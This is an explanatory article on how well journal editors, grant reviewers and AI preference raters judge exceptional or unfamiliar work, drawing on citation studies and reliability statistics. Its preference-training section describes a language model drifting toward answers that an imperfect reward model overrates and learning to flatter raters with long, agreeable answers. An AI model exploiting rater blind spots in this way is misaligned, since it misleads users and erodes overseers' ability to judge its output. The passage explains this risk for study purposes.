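# Can human evaluators recognize work better than what they already know?

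## The question, and how a misjudgment is measured

Most work in science and the arts reaches the public only after someone has judged it. Editors choose among manuscripts, funders choose among research proposals, and juries rank pianists and novels. More recently, AI companies have begun paying people to compare their models' answers, and they train the models on those choices. All of these people are *evaluators*, meaning people who score, rank or choose between pieces of work. It is easy to see how an evaluator spots work below their own standard, but much less obvious how they recognize work better than anything they could produce, or work built on ideas they have never met.

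### Unskilled and unfamiliar judges

People often confuse those last two situations. In one, the evaluator lacks skill. For example, someone with two years of piano lessons listens to two conservatory graduates play the same Chopin study. The listener knows the piece and has a fair idea of what good playing is, but may not hear the differences in touch and pedalling that would let a teacher decide who played better.

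In the other case, the evaluator is skilled but unfamiliar with the kind of work being judged. Suppose a master baker who has spent thirty years on wheat bread tastes injera, the sour, spongy Ethiopian flatbread, for the first time. That texture would be a fault in a wheat loaf, and the baker will notice it quickly. The baker's expertise may make the verdict more confident without making it better.

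Many everyday cases mix the two. A patient with no medical training has to choose between two surgeons' plans, one of which uses a technique introduced last year. The patient cannot tell excellent surgery from average surgery and has never heard of the technique.

The main reason to separate these situations is that they call for different remedies. A better pianist would judge the graduates better. A better wheat baker would be no help with injera, but someone who grew up eating it would be, even if they couldn't bake. Injera is hard for this baker to judge only because it is far from what the baker knows, which is *intellectual distance*. It is very old, so it lacks *novelty*, which is departure from everything that anyone has done before. If a work is merely distant, a well-placed evaluator exists somewhere and the difficulty is finding that person, but a truly novel work may have no such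 evaluator.

### False rejection and false acceptance

A *gatekeeper* is an evaluator whose decision admits or excludes the work. At most scientific journals, the gatekeeper is an editor, and outside reviewers only make recommendations (Bornmann and Daniel, 2010, *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication*). Sometimes the editor rejects a manuscript without consulting reviewers, which is called a *desk rejection*.

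Gatekeepers can go wrong in two directions. A *false acceptance* admits poor work. A *false rejection* turns away work that is in fact among the best. (Bornmann and Daniel use the statisticians' names, type I and type II errors.)

The words "among the best" matter because a gatekeeper with few places must reject good work however well they judge. Bornmann and Daniel illustrate this with a model from personnel selection. Suppose a journal receives 100 manuscripts, 80 of them good enough to print, and has room for 30. If the reviewers' scores track quality moderately well, about 28 of the 30 accepted manuscripts will be good, but the journal will also reject about 52 good ones. A flawless editor would still have to reject 50, so most of those rejections reflect a shortage of space rather than misjudgment.

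Anyone who counts false rejections therefore has to decide how well a rejected paper must later do for its rejection to count as an error. Error rates based on different thresholds are not comparable. Bornmann and Daniel count a rejection as an error if the paper later does at least as well as the average accepted one. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, use two thresholds. One is whether the rejected paper gathers more citations than the median article in the journal that rejected it. The other is whether it ends up in the top tenth of the journal that eventually publishes it, which is usually a less prominent one.

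False acceptances are easier to study than false rejections, because a poor paper stays published and readers can find its faults. Rejected work often disappears. Its author may abandon it, rewrite it beyond recognition, or publish it years later under another title, and journals rarely disclose what they turned down. The obvious experiment, sending one manuscript to several journals at once, breaks publishing ethics rules.

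Misjudgments are even harder to measure for grants, because a rejected proposal describes research that may never happen, whereas a rejected paper at least exists. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a rare exception. In 2009, stimulus money allowed the US National Institutes of Health to fund proposals that its normal budget would have left out, so researchers could see what came of them. More often, studies of grant review compare only funded projects and so include no rejections.

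To study false rejection, then, researchers first have to trace what became of the work, and each way of doing so loses something:

- Bornmann and Daniel took 1,021 manuscripts that the chemistry journal *Angewandte Chemie International Edition* had rejected and searched literature databases for them. They found 94% in other journals, which is an unusually complete trace.
- Paine and Fox worked backwards, asking authors of published ecology papers where they had sent the manuscript before. About a quarter replied. The design cannot reach a manuscript that never appeared anywhere.
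- Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, used ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that leaves rejected submissions open to the public. They could match about 70% of the borderline rejections they studied to a later record.

The remaining submissions are hard to trace even with a determined search. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) reports a close look at 150 rejected submissions that the researchers had failed to link to any later version. They found a later version of eight. For another 107, they found a possible match that they could neither confirm nor rule out.

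The lost manuscripts might be the weakest of all, or they might include the worst misjudgments, good papers whose authors believed the verdict and stopped. Counting the lost manuscripts could only add to the number of false rejections found among traced papers, but it could move the rate in either direction. If most of the lost work was poor, false rejections make up a smaller share of all rejections than of the traced ones.

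### Reliability and validity

This research often discusses two properties of evaluators, reliability and validity. *Reliability* is how closely evaluators of the same work agree. Researchers often report it as an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the works themselves rather than from who scored them. *Validity* is how closely the scores track true quality. ASCD's *What's Valid?*, a column for teachers, gives the example of a bathroom scale, which may measure its owner's weight accurately but not their skill at solving problems.

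In an invented competition, three wheat bakers give each of four breads a score out of ten. Bread D is a superb injera, and people who know both wheat bread and injera well would rank it first.

| | Baker 1 | Baker 2 | Baker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread A | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Bread B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Bread C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bread D (injera) | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The intraclass correlation of these scores is about 0.97 out of a possible 1, but all three bakers have put the best bread last. Adding a fourth baker with the same training would make the result seem more reliable without adding information. Averaging over judges reduces errors that belong to individuals, such as one baker's dislike of caraway or another's head cold, but not errors they all share. Artstein and Poesio make the same point in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, where they note that two witnesses to the same event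 may share a prejudice and both be wrong about what happened.

Disagreement between evaluators is more informative than agreement. If they contradict each other about the same work, either some of them are mistaken or the scoring scheme does not suit the material. Low reliability therefore limits how valid the scores can be, while high reliability removes that limit without showing that the scores are valid.

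### Outcome proxies

Nobody can measure quality directly, so researchers assess validity by comparing the scores with an *outcome proxy*, a later result that anyone can observe. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures are "proxies for quality, not quality itself".

In science, the usual proxy is citations, the number of later papers that refer to a work. Bornmann and Daniel defend citations as a measure of impact on other scientists, which they consider one important part of quality. Paine and Fox accept them as the best available indicator but note that they miss influence that doesn't lead to a reference, as when a study changes how foresters manage a wood. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which evaluates a tool for identifying rejected papers that deserve a second look, notes that applied papers typically get more citations than theoretical papers of comparable quality. Authors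 who are already prominent also get extra citations, a pattern sociologists call the Matthew effect.

The timing of citation counts is another problem. Many studies count citations over a fixed period, three years in Bornmann and Daniel's case, so a paper that the field takes up slowly will look like a failure. Ibrahim and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that novel work fares badly both with reviewers and in early citation counts. Early counts may therefore make reviewers' misjudgments of novel work look correct.

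Citation counts themselves can be wrong. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) contains two sets of citation data for the same 123 papers, both cut off twelve months after the same starting point. In the older data, 57% of the papers had no citations, compared with 8% in the newer data. Most of the difference came from existing citations that the first collection had missed.

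A deeper difficulty is that acceptance itself brings attention. If a famous journal accepts one of two equally good manuscripts and the other comes out a year later somewhere obscure, more people will read the first, and authors like to cite well-known journals. Some years later, the accepted paper has more citations and the editor seems to have chosen well, even though neither manuscript was better. Paine and Fox describe this as a halo effect. Because of it, a simple comparison of accepted and rejected papers makes the gatekeeper's judgment look better than it was. A rejected paper that overtakes the accepted ones is therefore fairly strong evidence of a mistake, since it started at a disadvantage. But reviewers' comments can improve a paper after its rejection, so the version that succeeded may be better than the one the editor saw.

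Other proxies avoid some of these problems but have others. In the arts, researchers can look at later prizes or competition results. However, a prize jury is another panel of evaluators, quite possibly with the same training as the first, and it can only consider work that has already got past some gatekeeper. Audience ratings include people outside the profession, but those people chose to attend, may have read the reviews beforehand, and can also be unfamiliar with what they are hearing.

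Replication, in which researchers repeat a study to see whether they get the same result, comes closer to testing truth. It does not test importance, since a trivial finding can replicate perfectly. A failed replication is also harder to interpret than it seems. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* argues that low replication rates do not imply that most science is wrong, and objects to sorting findings simply into true and false.

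The most reliable proxy is a machine-checked proof. A mathematician or an AI model writes the proof in a formal language, and a computer program verifies every step, so reputation and fashion do not affect the result. This method applies to little outside mathematics and some software. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and a correct proof may interest no one.

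### Preference training

AI companies build human judgment directly into their products, so the same errors can affect those products too. A language model begins as a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. *Preference training* adjusts this model using human choices between its answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

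Developers usually start by training the model to imitate good answers that people have written. After that:

1. Raters compare answers. A rater sees a question with two or more answers and says which is better. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One answer consists of the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking the latest sources, and the rater preferred it.
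2. A *reward model* learns the raters' choices. This is a second model, which developers train on a large collection of comparisons until it can predict which answer a rater would pick. It can then score any answer, including answers that no human has read.
3. The developers train the AI model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Companies seldom do this only once. They go on collecting comparisons and updating the reward model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

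The method draws on the idea that telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one. Lambert points out in a textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the answer a rater chooses only has to be better than the alternatives on the screen, and all the answers may be wrong.

The South African question shows how a rater's blind spot can affect the reward model. A rater who follows the news picks Ramaphosa because they know the answer is right, while one who doesn't may pick it because it is longer and sounds careful. The two choices look identical in the data. If long, careful-sounding answers tend to win, the reward model will score them higher, even on questions where length and caution have nothing to do with being right. Lambert lists preferences for long answers and for answers that agree with the user among the biases that can pass from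 raters to the finished model.

Raters' individual quirks partly cancel out over many comparisons, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) argues that where experts disagree badly enough, a reward model learns their idiosyncrasies as much as it learns quality. A blind spot that all the raters share does not cancel out at all, so adding a fourth wheat baker would not have corrected the verdict on the injera.

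The last step of training can then enlarge the error. Liu and colleagues explain that the AI model shifts toward answers that the reward model overrates, including kinds that were rare or absent when the raters made their choices. A reward model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about the answers that training favors. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) raises the question of whether raters have enough expertise, and cites research suggesting that such training may produce mistakes that people find increasingly hard to detect.

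Raters can also reject good answers. An answer that is better than the rater can appreciate will win no more often than an ordinary one, and it may win less often if it looks strange. Training then does not make the model more likely to write answers like it. An author whose manuscript is rejected can submit it to another journal and perhaps prove the first editor wrong, but a losing answer is not judged again, and nobody tracks how it would have fared.

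Developers now use AI models as well as human raters to make these judgments. Lambert describes the proportion of each as unknown for the latest systems, and an AI judge may have biases of its own. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer directly. Liu and colleagues regard such checks as a complement to human feedback, because they capture only a narrow part of quality and cannot assess tone or general helpfulness. Automatic checkers can also misjudge unfamiliar answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that rule-based checkers for mathematics sometimes reject a correct answer because their rules do not cover its format.

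## How often journals turn away the papers that later matter most

Perhaps the most famous story of a journal refusing a great paper is *Nature*'s rejection of Enrico Fermi's 1933 theory of beta decay, a form of radioactivity. The economists Joshua Gans and George Shepherd collected leading economists' accounts of having classic papers rejected, and Juan Miguel Campanario gathered similar cases from Nobel laureates. These stories show that editors sometimes reject excellent work, but not how often.

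Collections of stories about rejected classics cannot show how often journals reject such papers, because collectors start with papers that are now admired and look for rejections in their past. They leave out classics that the first journal accepted, and they miss papers that might have become classics if their authors had not given up after a rejection. It is also unclear what rate would be surprising, since a journal that chose 6% of its submissions by lottery would, on average, reject 94% of future classics.

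Surveys of successful authors have much the same problem. In one, quoted on the publisher PLOS's EveryONE blog, researchers wrote to 815 authors of highly cited articles about resistance to their ideas. Of the 132 who replied, 47 had had no trouble with referees, editors or other scientists, leaving 85 who had. The share of all 815 who met resistance could therefore be anywhere from about 10%, if none of those who didn't reply had trouble, to 94%, if all of them did. Calculating a usable rate requires starting from all the papers a journal received.

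### Fourteen rejected papers

In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) tracked 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three elite medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* (now *The BMJ*) and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62 of them, and 808, including those 62, were eventually published. The researchers compared how often these 808 were cited.

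On the whole, the editors and reviewers judged well. The accepted papers got more citations on average than the rejected ones, and among the rejected papers, those that editors had sent out for review did better than those they had desk-rejected. Papers with higher reviewer scores also tended to get more citations, but Clancy notes that this relationship was fairly weak for the 89 papers rejected after review and could have been noise for the 40 accepted after review.

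But the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, roughly the top 2% of those published, and had desk-rejected 12 of them. The most-cited paper they accepted ranked 15th. This led Siler and colleagues to ask whether peer review is poorly equipped to pick out the most influential work.

### What a lottery would have done

Fourteen misses out of fourteen sounds damning, but the journals accepted very few papers of any kind. Suppose someone had picked 62 of the 808 published papers at random. On average, the picks would have included only about one of the top 14 (14 × 62/808 ≈ 1.07). The chance that they would have included none is

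(746/808) × (745/807) × … × (733/795) ≈ 0.32.

Each factor is the chance that the next of the 14 papers also falls outside the 62. A lottery would therefore have missed all 14 about 32% of the time.

The number 14 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody fixed it in advance. It is the count of rejected papers that ranked above the most-cited accepted one. If the 62 accepted papers had been chosen by lottery, the most cited of them would have ranked about 13th on average, and the actual rank was 15th.

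So the top of the list shows no sign of skill, but it doesn't rule out a little. If the journals had been twice as likely to accept one of these papers as an average one, there would still have been about a 10% chance that they rejected all 14. If they had been three times as likely, that chance would have been below 3%. The result is hard to reconcile with a strong ability to spot the very best papers.

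The result also does not show a bias against the best papers. Showing bias would require the journals to do clearly worse than a lottery, but a lottery would accept only one of the 14, which leaves almost no room to do worse. Editors who disliked brilliant work could easily have produced the same list as editors who chose blindly.

The desk rejections also need to be compared with the overall rate. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014), editors desk-rejected 722 of the 1,008 manuscripts, or 72%. At that rate, they would desk-reject about 10 of any 14 papers, compared with the 12 observed. The expected number may be slightly lower for papers that were later published, since desk-rejected manuscripts could be less likely to reach print. Desk rejection on this scale is normal at leading journals. The University of Vermont describes a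 study of five years of submissions to *Science* in which editors rejected about 80% before review.

Reviewers' scores tracked citations on average, yet the journals missed every one of the top papers. A weak relationship combined with a low acceptance rate leads to roughly that outcome. Suppose that scores and citations both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A journal that accepts the top 8% by score would then take only about one in six of the papers in the top 2% by citations, which is about twice as many as it would by choosing at random. Even with a correlation of 0.5, far higher than these studies suggest, it would reject about six in ten.

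### Did the editors want citations?

Theodora Bloom, executive editor of *The BMJ*, replied to the study the week it came out. In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014) explained that the journal's research editors look for work that might change clinical practice and will interest a broad readership, not for papers that other scientists will cite. Bloom also separated two jobs that critics of peer review tend to confuse. Specialist reviewers check whether the work is sound, while editors decide whether it suits the journal. Editors rejected most of the 14 papers as unsuitable before any reviewer had seen them.

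This defense is reasonable, because a new laboratory technique may collect thousands of citations from other laboratories and be of no use to a family doctor, and an editor who sends it to a specialist journal has made no mistake. Siler and colleagues accept that some of the rejected manuscripts may have belonged in specialist journals. Finding out how many of the 14 this explains would require checking each one, and Bloom concedes that the finding's meaning is uncertain without such a check. If fit explains most of them, the study provides little evidence about whether editors can recognize outstanding work, because they were judging whether each paper suited their journal.

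A later experiment at the same journal avoids this difficulty by asking editors about citations directly. In *Evaluation of Editors' Abilities to Estimate Citation Potential of Research Manuscripts*, Schroter, Weber and colleagues had ten *BMJ* editors forecast citations for 530 manuscripts that had already been through peer review. The editors predicted whether each would get no citations, fewer than the journal's average, about the average, or more. The researchers then compared these forecasts with actual citations in the year of publication and the year after.

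Nine of the ten editors put half of the manuscripts or fewer in the right category, and the best managed 54%. Since 57% of the papers ended up below the journal's average, an editor who always answered "below average" would have done about as well as the best of the ten. Higher forecasts did tend to go with higher citation counts. The papers the journal accepted had a median of 12 citations, against 5 for the rejected ones, though some of that gap may come from the prestige of appearing in *The BMJ*. The editors also had a hard task, because the weakest submissions had already been removed and the remaining ones were more alike.

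According to *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors, the medical-journal study suggests that strategies which raise average quality may also raise the risk of rejecting outstanding or unconventional work. An editor who fills the journal with solid, predictable papers will publish few bad ones, but will also pass over papers that might turn out either brilliant or wrong. Fourteen papers are too few to show whether reviewers mark down work because it is novel.

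### Thirty thousand economics papers

Card and DellaVigna (2017), in *What do Editors Maximize?*, studied a sample of economics papers large enough to test how well journals judge the very best ones. They assembled anonymous records of about 30,000 submissions to four leading journals: the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *Journal of the European Economic Association* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. They counted citations in Google Scholar, which includes unpublished papers. Economists usually circulate drafts long before publication, so a rejected paper can gather citations before another journal publishes it.

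The recommendations of referees, as economists call reviewers, predicted how often papers were later cited. Papers with two referees averaged about 6 citations when both recommended rejection, about 30 when both strongly recommended inviting a revision, and about 12 when there was one verdict of each kind. (These averages are on a logarithmic scale, which keeps a few hugely cited papers from dominating.)

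The referees' opinions also predicted which papers would become hits. Card and DellaVigna repeated the analysis for papers at the very top of each year's submissions, counting as many hits as there were papers invited for revision. The features that predicted citations in general also predicted these hits. Clancy reports from a later version of the study that referees' recommendations also predicted which papers would reach the top 2%. That is about the same share as the 14 medical papers, but it includes hundreds of economics papers, enough to detect a modest degree of skill.

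The editors' own contribution is harder to isolate, because they mostly followed the referees. Card and DellaVigna estimate it with a simple model. Some of a paper's quality is predictable from the referees' recommendations, the authors' publication record and other recorded facts. Call the rest φ. After reading the paper, the editor has a private impression s = φ + ζ, where ζ is error. The correlation between the impression and the hidden part of quality is then

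ρ = √(σ²φ / (σ²φ + σ²ζ)),

where σ²φ and σ²ζ are the variances of φ and ζ. A perceptive editor has a small ζ and a ρ close to 1. Such an editor's chosen papers should gather many more citations than rejected papers with equally good reports. From the gap that they observed, the researchers put ρ at about 0.2. Squaring that number gives the share of the hidden variation that the editor's impression accounts for, which is only about 4%.

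Even this estimate may be too high, since acceptance can attract citations. For recent submissions, most of which had not yet appeared in a journal, the estimate dropped to 0.13. The editors knew only a little beyond what the referees' recommendations contained.

Comparing desk-rejected papers with papers rejected after review is a cleaner test, because neither group had the prestige of acceptance. The papers that the journals rejected after review gathered roughly 80% more citations than the desk-rejected ones, even though editors made the desk rejections without advice from referees.

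Editors at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* sent about 40% of submissions to referees. On average, these papers ranked at the 65th percentile of that year's submissions by citations, halfway between the 50th expected from a lottery and the 80th possible with perfect foresight. At the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, where editors sent out about 65%, the average was the 53rd percentile, only a little better than a lottery, while perfect foresight would have given 67.5. Card and DellaVigna describe the screening at both journals as about 80% efficient, but they calculate this by dividing the actual percentile by the one possible with perfect foresight. A lottery would score 63% at the first journal and 74% at the second on the same measure.

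The study also found a systematic kind of false rejection, of papers by prolific authors. Among papers with similar referee recommendations, those by authors with eight recent publications in good journals received two to three times as many citations as those by authors with none. The editors allowed for only a small part of this difference. The papers by prolific authors that they rejected at the desk stage later received more citations on average than the papers by authors with no publications that they sent to review.

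Card and DellaVigna tested whether prolific authors attract more citations than they deserve by showing economists matched pairs of published papers and asking what the ratio of their citations should be. The economists' preferred ratios were 2% less favorable to the prolific authors than the actual ratios, with a margin of error of several points. The economists saw the actual citation counts before answering, which may have pulled their answers toward the actual ratios. Taken at face value, the survey suggests that referees and editors held prolific authors to a higher standard and rejected good papers as a result.

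### Grant reviewers and the best projects

Grant reviewers have a harder job than journal editors because they judge research that has not been done yet. Li and Agha (2015), reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, examined 137,215 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. A review committee had given each application a percentile score, where lower was better. The researchers counted the publications, citations and patents that followed.

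They wanted to know whether reviewers learned anything from the proposal that they could not have learned from the applicant's CV. They compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's past papers and citations, earlier grants, career stage and institution. After these adjustments, grants that scored one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) still had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications.

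The differences were larger for exceptional papers. The same worsening in score was associated with 16% fewer papers in the top 5% by citations, 19% fewer in the top 1%, and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. Reviewers showed most of their skill at the favorable end of the scale. A grant with a score near 0 produced about 0.05 more top-0.1% papers than one near 10, enough to double the average number per grant. Between scores of 20 and 30, the difference was only 0.0004. But Li and Agha found no sign that scores improved on the CV in screening out projects that led to rarely cited work.

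This is nearly the reverse of the worry about medical journals, but the sample included only funded projects, so Li and Agha say they cannot directly test whether the NIH rejects high-potential applications. They think it unlikely because better scores were associated with more influential work across almost all of the funded range. That inference assumes the pattern continues below the funding cutoff, which one part of their data gives some reason to doubt. About 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50 and were funded only because NIH staff made an exception. Among these, grants with worse scores tended to receive more citations. Staff presumably chose them carefully, so they are not typical of low-scoring proposals, but they do show that the committees gave poor scores to some good proposals.

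The strength of the main result is also disputed. Clancy describes a reanalysis by Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, who concluded that scores outside the top few percent predicted nothing. Clancy suspects they disagree because they used raw citation counts, which let a few very large values strongly affect the result, and prefers the logarithmic approach. In either analysis, the scores are weak predictors of how most individual projects will turn out.

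The 2009 stimulus money let the NIH fund proposals it would otherwise have rejected. Clancy summarizes a study in which Park, Lee and Kim compared these lower-scoring projects with ones funded from the normal budget. The normally funded projects had a 7% chance of producing a paper in the top 5% by citations, compared with 4% for the stimulus-funded ones. Reviewers had scored the more successful group higher, but the proposals they would have turned away were still more than half as likely to produce such a paper.

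### Two different error rates

Researchers disagree about how often journals reject excellent papers, partly because they divide by different totals. Some calculate the share of rejected papers that turned out to be excellent, while others calculate the share of excellent papers that a journal rejected. For the same set of decisions, the first share can be very low even when the second is very high.

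*The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2011) followed 507 submissions to the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, which published 128 of them. A paper counted as high-impact if it gathered more citations in three years than the average for the whole group, and unpublished papers counted as having none. The journal published 73 of the high-impact papers and did not publish the other 92.

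| | What counts as a top paper | Share of unaccepted papers that were top papers | Share of top papers that went unaccepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siler and colleagues | Among the 14 most cited of 808 | 14 of 946 (1.5%) | 14 of 14 (100%) |
| Jackson and colleagues | More citations than the group's average | 92 of 379 (24%) | 92 of 165 (56%) |

The 379 include 48 manuscripts that authors withdrew or never resubmitted after the journal asked for changes. The two rows use different definitions of a top paper, so they can't be used to rank the journals.

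Jackson and colleagues count 71% of the journal's decisions as correct, but rejecting every paper would have been correct 67% of the time, because most papers fell below the threshold for high impact. A lottery is a fairer comparison. Of the 128 papers the journal accepted, 73 were high-impact, compared with about 42 if the same number had been chosen at random. Reviewers' scores alone were much less useful than the editors' final decisions. When a high-impact paper was compared with a low-impact one, the high-impact paper had the better score only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Decisions were more accurate for papers with three reviewers than for those with two, perhaps because some of the error came from disagreement between reviewers.

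The most reassuring figures come from ecology. Paine and Fox used authors' accounts of 10,580 manuscripts published in 146 journals. Of the papers that a journal had rejected, only 3.8% later received more citations than that journal's median article. Like the 1.5% in the table, this is a share of rejections, so journals could still have turned away a large part of the best work. The rejected papers were also at a disadvantage in gathering citations, because 78% of them went next to a less prominent journal.

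Another of their comparisons largely avoids that handicap. Some authors resubmitted to a journal with a similar impact factor, which is the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles. Their papers gathered 16% fewer citations than the median paper sent to that second journal first. Both groups appeared in the same journal, so the first journal's decision seems to have been informative. However, the gap is fairly small, and the rejected papers had a chance to improve after review.

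Journals with higher impact factors were generally better at this sorting, though some prominent journals did no better than much less prominent ones. The evidence on top papers is mixed. A paper that would end up in the top tenth of its journal was only 23% as likely as an ordinary paper to be desk-rejected, and 41% as likely to be rejected after review. Yet 9.2% of rejected manuscripts reached the top tenth of the journal that finally published them, close to the 10% expected of ordinary papers. The two results come from different subsets of the data. Authors also seem to have underreported rejections. At five journals with known rejection rates, the survey answers implied rates only 58% to 71% as high.

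Older studies often judged rejections by the impact factor of the journal that eventually published the paper. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* (Casnici, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2017) reviews many of these studies. In one, other journals published 609 of the 926 manuscripts that the *British Journal of Surgery* had rejected, but only 14 of the 609 appeared in a journal with a higher impact factor. For the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*, the figure was 24 out of 315. Authors usually try the most prestigious journal first and then move down, so these numbers reflect where authors submit as much as how good their papers are.

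When a wrongly rejected paper does get published, the usual harm is delay. Several of the medical studies that Casnici and colleagues review found gaps of 14 to 18 months between rejection and publication. In the ecology survey, papers rejected at least once took an average of 478 days from first submission to print. Clancy notes that none of the highly cited papers rejected by the three medical journals took longer than about 500 days to appear elsewhere, perhaps because the next journal saw their merit or because their authors resubmitted quickly.

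Casnici and colleagues searched for 456 manuscripts that the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* had rejected over 14 years, including any that had appeared as conference papers or working papers rather than articles. They found 183 of them, and some of the other 273 were probably never published.

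## How much of the error is disagreement between evaluators

In most studies of journals and funders, reviewers' scores predict later success only weakly. One reason may be that a score depends heavily on who gives it. If two competent reviewers of the same paper often disagree, an editor or funder who relies on either of them will sometimes reject excellent work by chance. This can happen without any prejudice against new or difficult ideas, so it helps to know how many false rejections disagreement alone could produce.

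### A score as quality plus noise

In the simplest model, a score is the work's true quality plus an error, called noise. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) divides the noise into three parts, using a scheme from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors.

Suppose several judges score the entries in a short-story competition out of ten. One judge gives every story about a point less than the others do. This is *level noise*, a judge's steady harshness or leniency. Another judge is no harsher than the rest overall but dislikes ghost stories and always scores them low. This is *pattern noise*, which comes from pairing a particular judge with a particular work. A third judge gives a story 5 late on Friday and would have given it 7 on Monday morning, which is *occasion noise*. In symbols, the score that judge j gives to work i is

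s_ij = q_i + l_j + p_ij + o_ij,

where q is quality and l, p and o are the level, pattern and occasion noise.

Level noise does no harm if one judge scores every story, because every story loses the same number of points. It matters when different works go to different judges, as papers and proposals usually do. An error that all the judges share is part of q in this model.

Occasion noise is hard to observe because evaluators rarely score the same work twice. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, found no earlier measurements of it for grant reviewers. They asked experienced reviewers to score summaries of invented proposals, and 83 of them scored the same summaries again two weeks later. For a proposal with no weaknesses, the intraclass correlation between the first and second overall scores was 0.61. Everyone was scoring the same proposal,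 so about 60% of the variation between reviewers reflected differences in strictness or opinion that persisted over the two weeks, while the rest reflected differences that did not.

For a proposal with a risky method, the figure was zero. Reviewers who scored it higher than their colleagues the first time were no more likely to do so the second time. The zero may be due to chance, since only 26 people scored the proposal twice and two other proposals with weaknesses had figures of 0.53 and 0.62.

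### Four Norwegian funders

Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 grant applications, written by 6,014 reviewers for four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. They published their questions and methods before running the analysis. After they dropped incomplete records and any application with fewer than two comparable reviews, 89,284 reviews remained.

Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7, and on average a score was 0.57 points away from the mean for that application. This disagreement was substantial relative to the overall spread of scores, which had a standard deviation of only 1.08.

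Stable habits of individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in how far scores fell from the mean. Another 24% came from the applications, some of which divided their reviewers more than others did. The largest part, 55%, was residual variation, from particular pairings of reviewer and application or from chance. Nearly all the rest came from differences between funders, mainly because of one small fund with twelve reviewers.

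The 3.1% is a share of the variation in disagreement, not in the scores, so it does not measure level noise directly. In a more direct test, the researchers adjusted each reviewer's scores to remove harshness and leniency, and disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement was pattern or occasion noise, so a funder that corrected for its harshest reviewers would gain very little.

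Subject specialists disagreed with each other about 15% more than general panel members did, although the researchers had expected them to disagree less. Specialists may notice problems of theory or method on which informed people differ, or they may have received the most complex applications. Reviewers whose role required a more thorough assessment disagreed about 6% less, and disagreement fell by about 12% over ten years. Single-gender panels disagreed only about 2% less than evenly mixed ones. Of the team's 15 predictions, four were supported, seven showed no clear effect, and four showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

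### One reviewer or the average of several

The intraclass correlations for a single reviewer's score at the four Norwegian funders were 0.18 to 0.29, no better than the earlier figures of 0.17 to 0.37 that Hesselberg and colleagues cite for the US National Science Foundation. They also report average intraclass correlations of 0.50 to 0.65 for the four funders, but these describe the mean of all the reviews an application received, so they aren't comparable with the single-reviewer figures.

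Averages are more reliable because independent errors partly cancel. If the variance of quality is σ²q and the variance of one reviewer's noise is σ²e, the reliability of a single score is

ρ = σ²q / (σ²q + σ²e).

Averaging k independent reviews leaves σ²q unchanged and divides the noise variance by k. Substituting σ²e/k for σ²e and rearranging gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

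R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) estimated the reliability of scores in 23,414 reviews for the Austrian Science Fund. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.26. Proposals received 2.82 reviews on average, and averaging their scores raised the reliability to about 0.50.

Researchers often treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability. Solving the formula for k shows how many Austrian reviewers that would take:

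k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R)) = (0.75 × 0.74) / (0.26 × 0.25) ≈ 8.5.

Each proposal would need nine reviewers, about three times as many as it had. The Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14.

| Funder | Average distance from the mean score | Reliability of one review | Reviews per application | Reliability of the average | Reviews needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer Society | 0.66 | 0.29 | 4.7 | 0.65 | 8 |
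| Foundation Dam | 0.54 | 0.18 | 4.6 | 0.50 | 14 |
| Kavli Trust | 1.00 | 0.26 | 4.5 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council | 0.56 | 0.23 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 11 |

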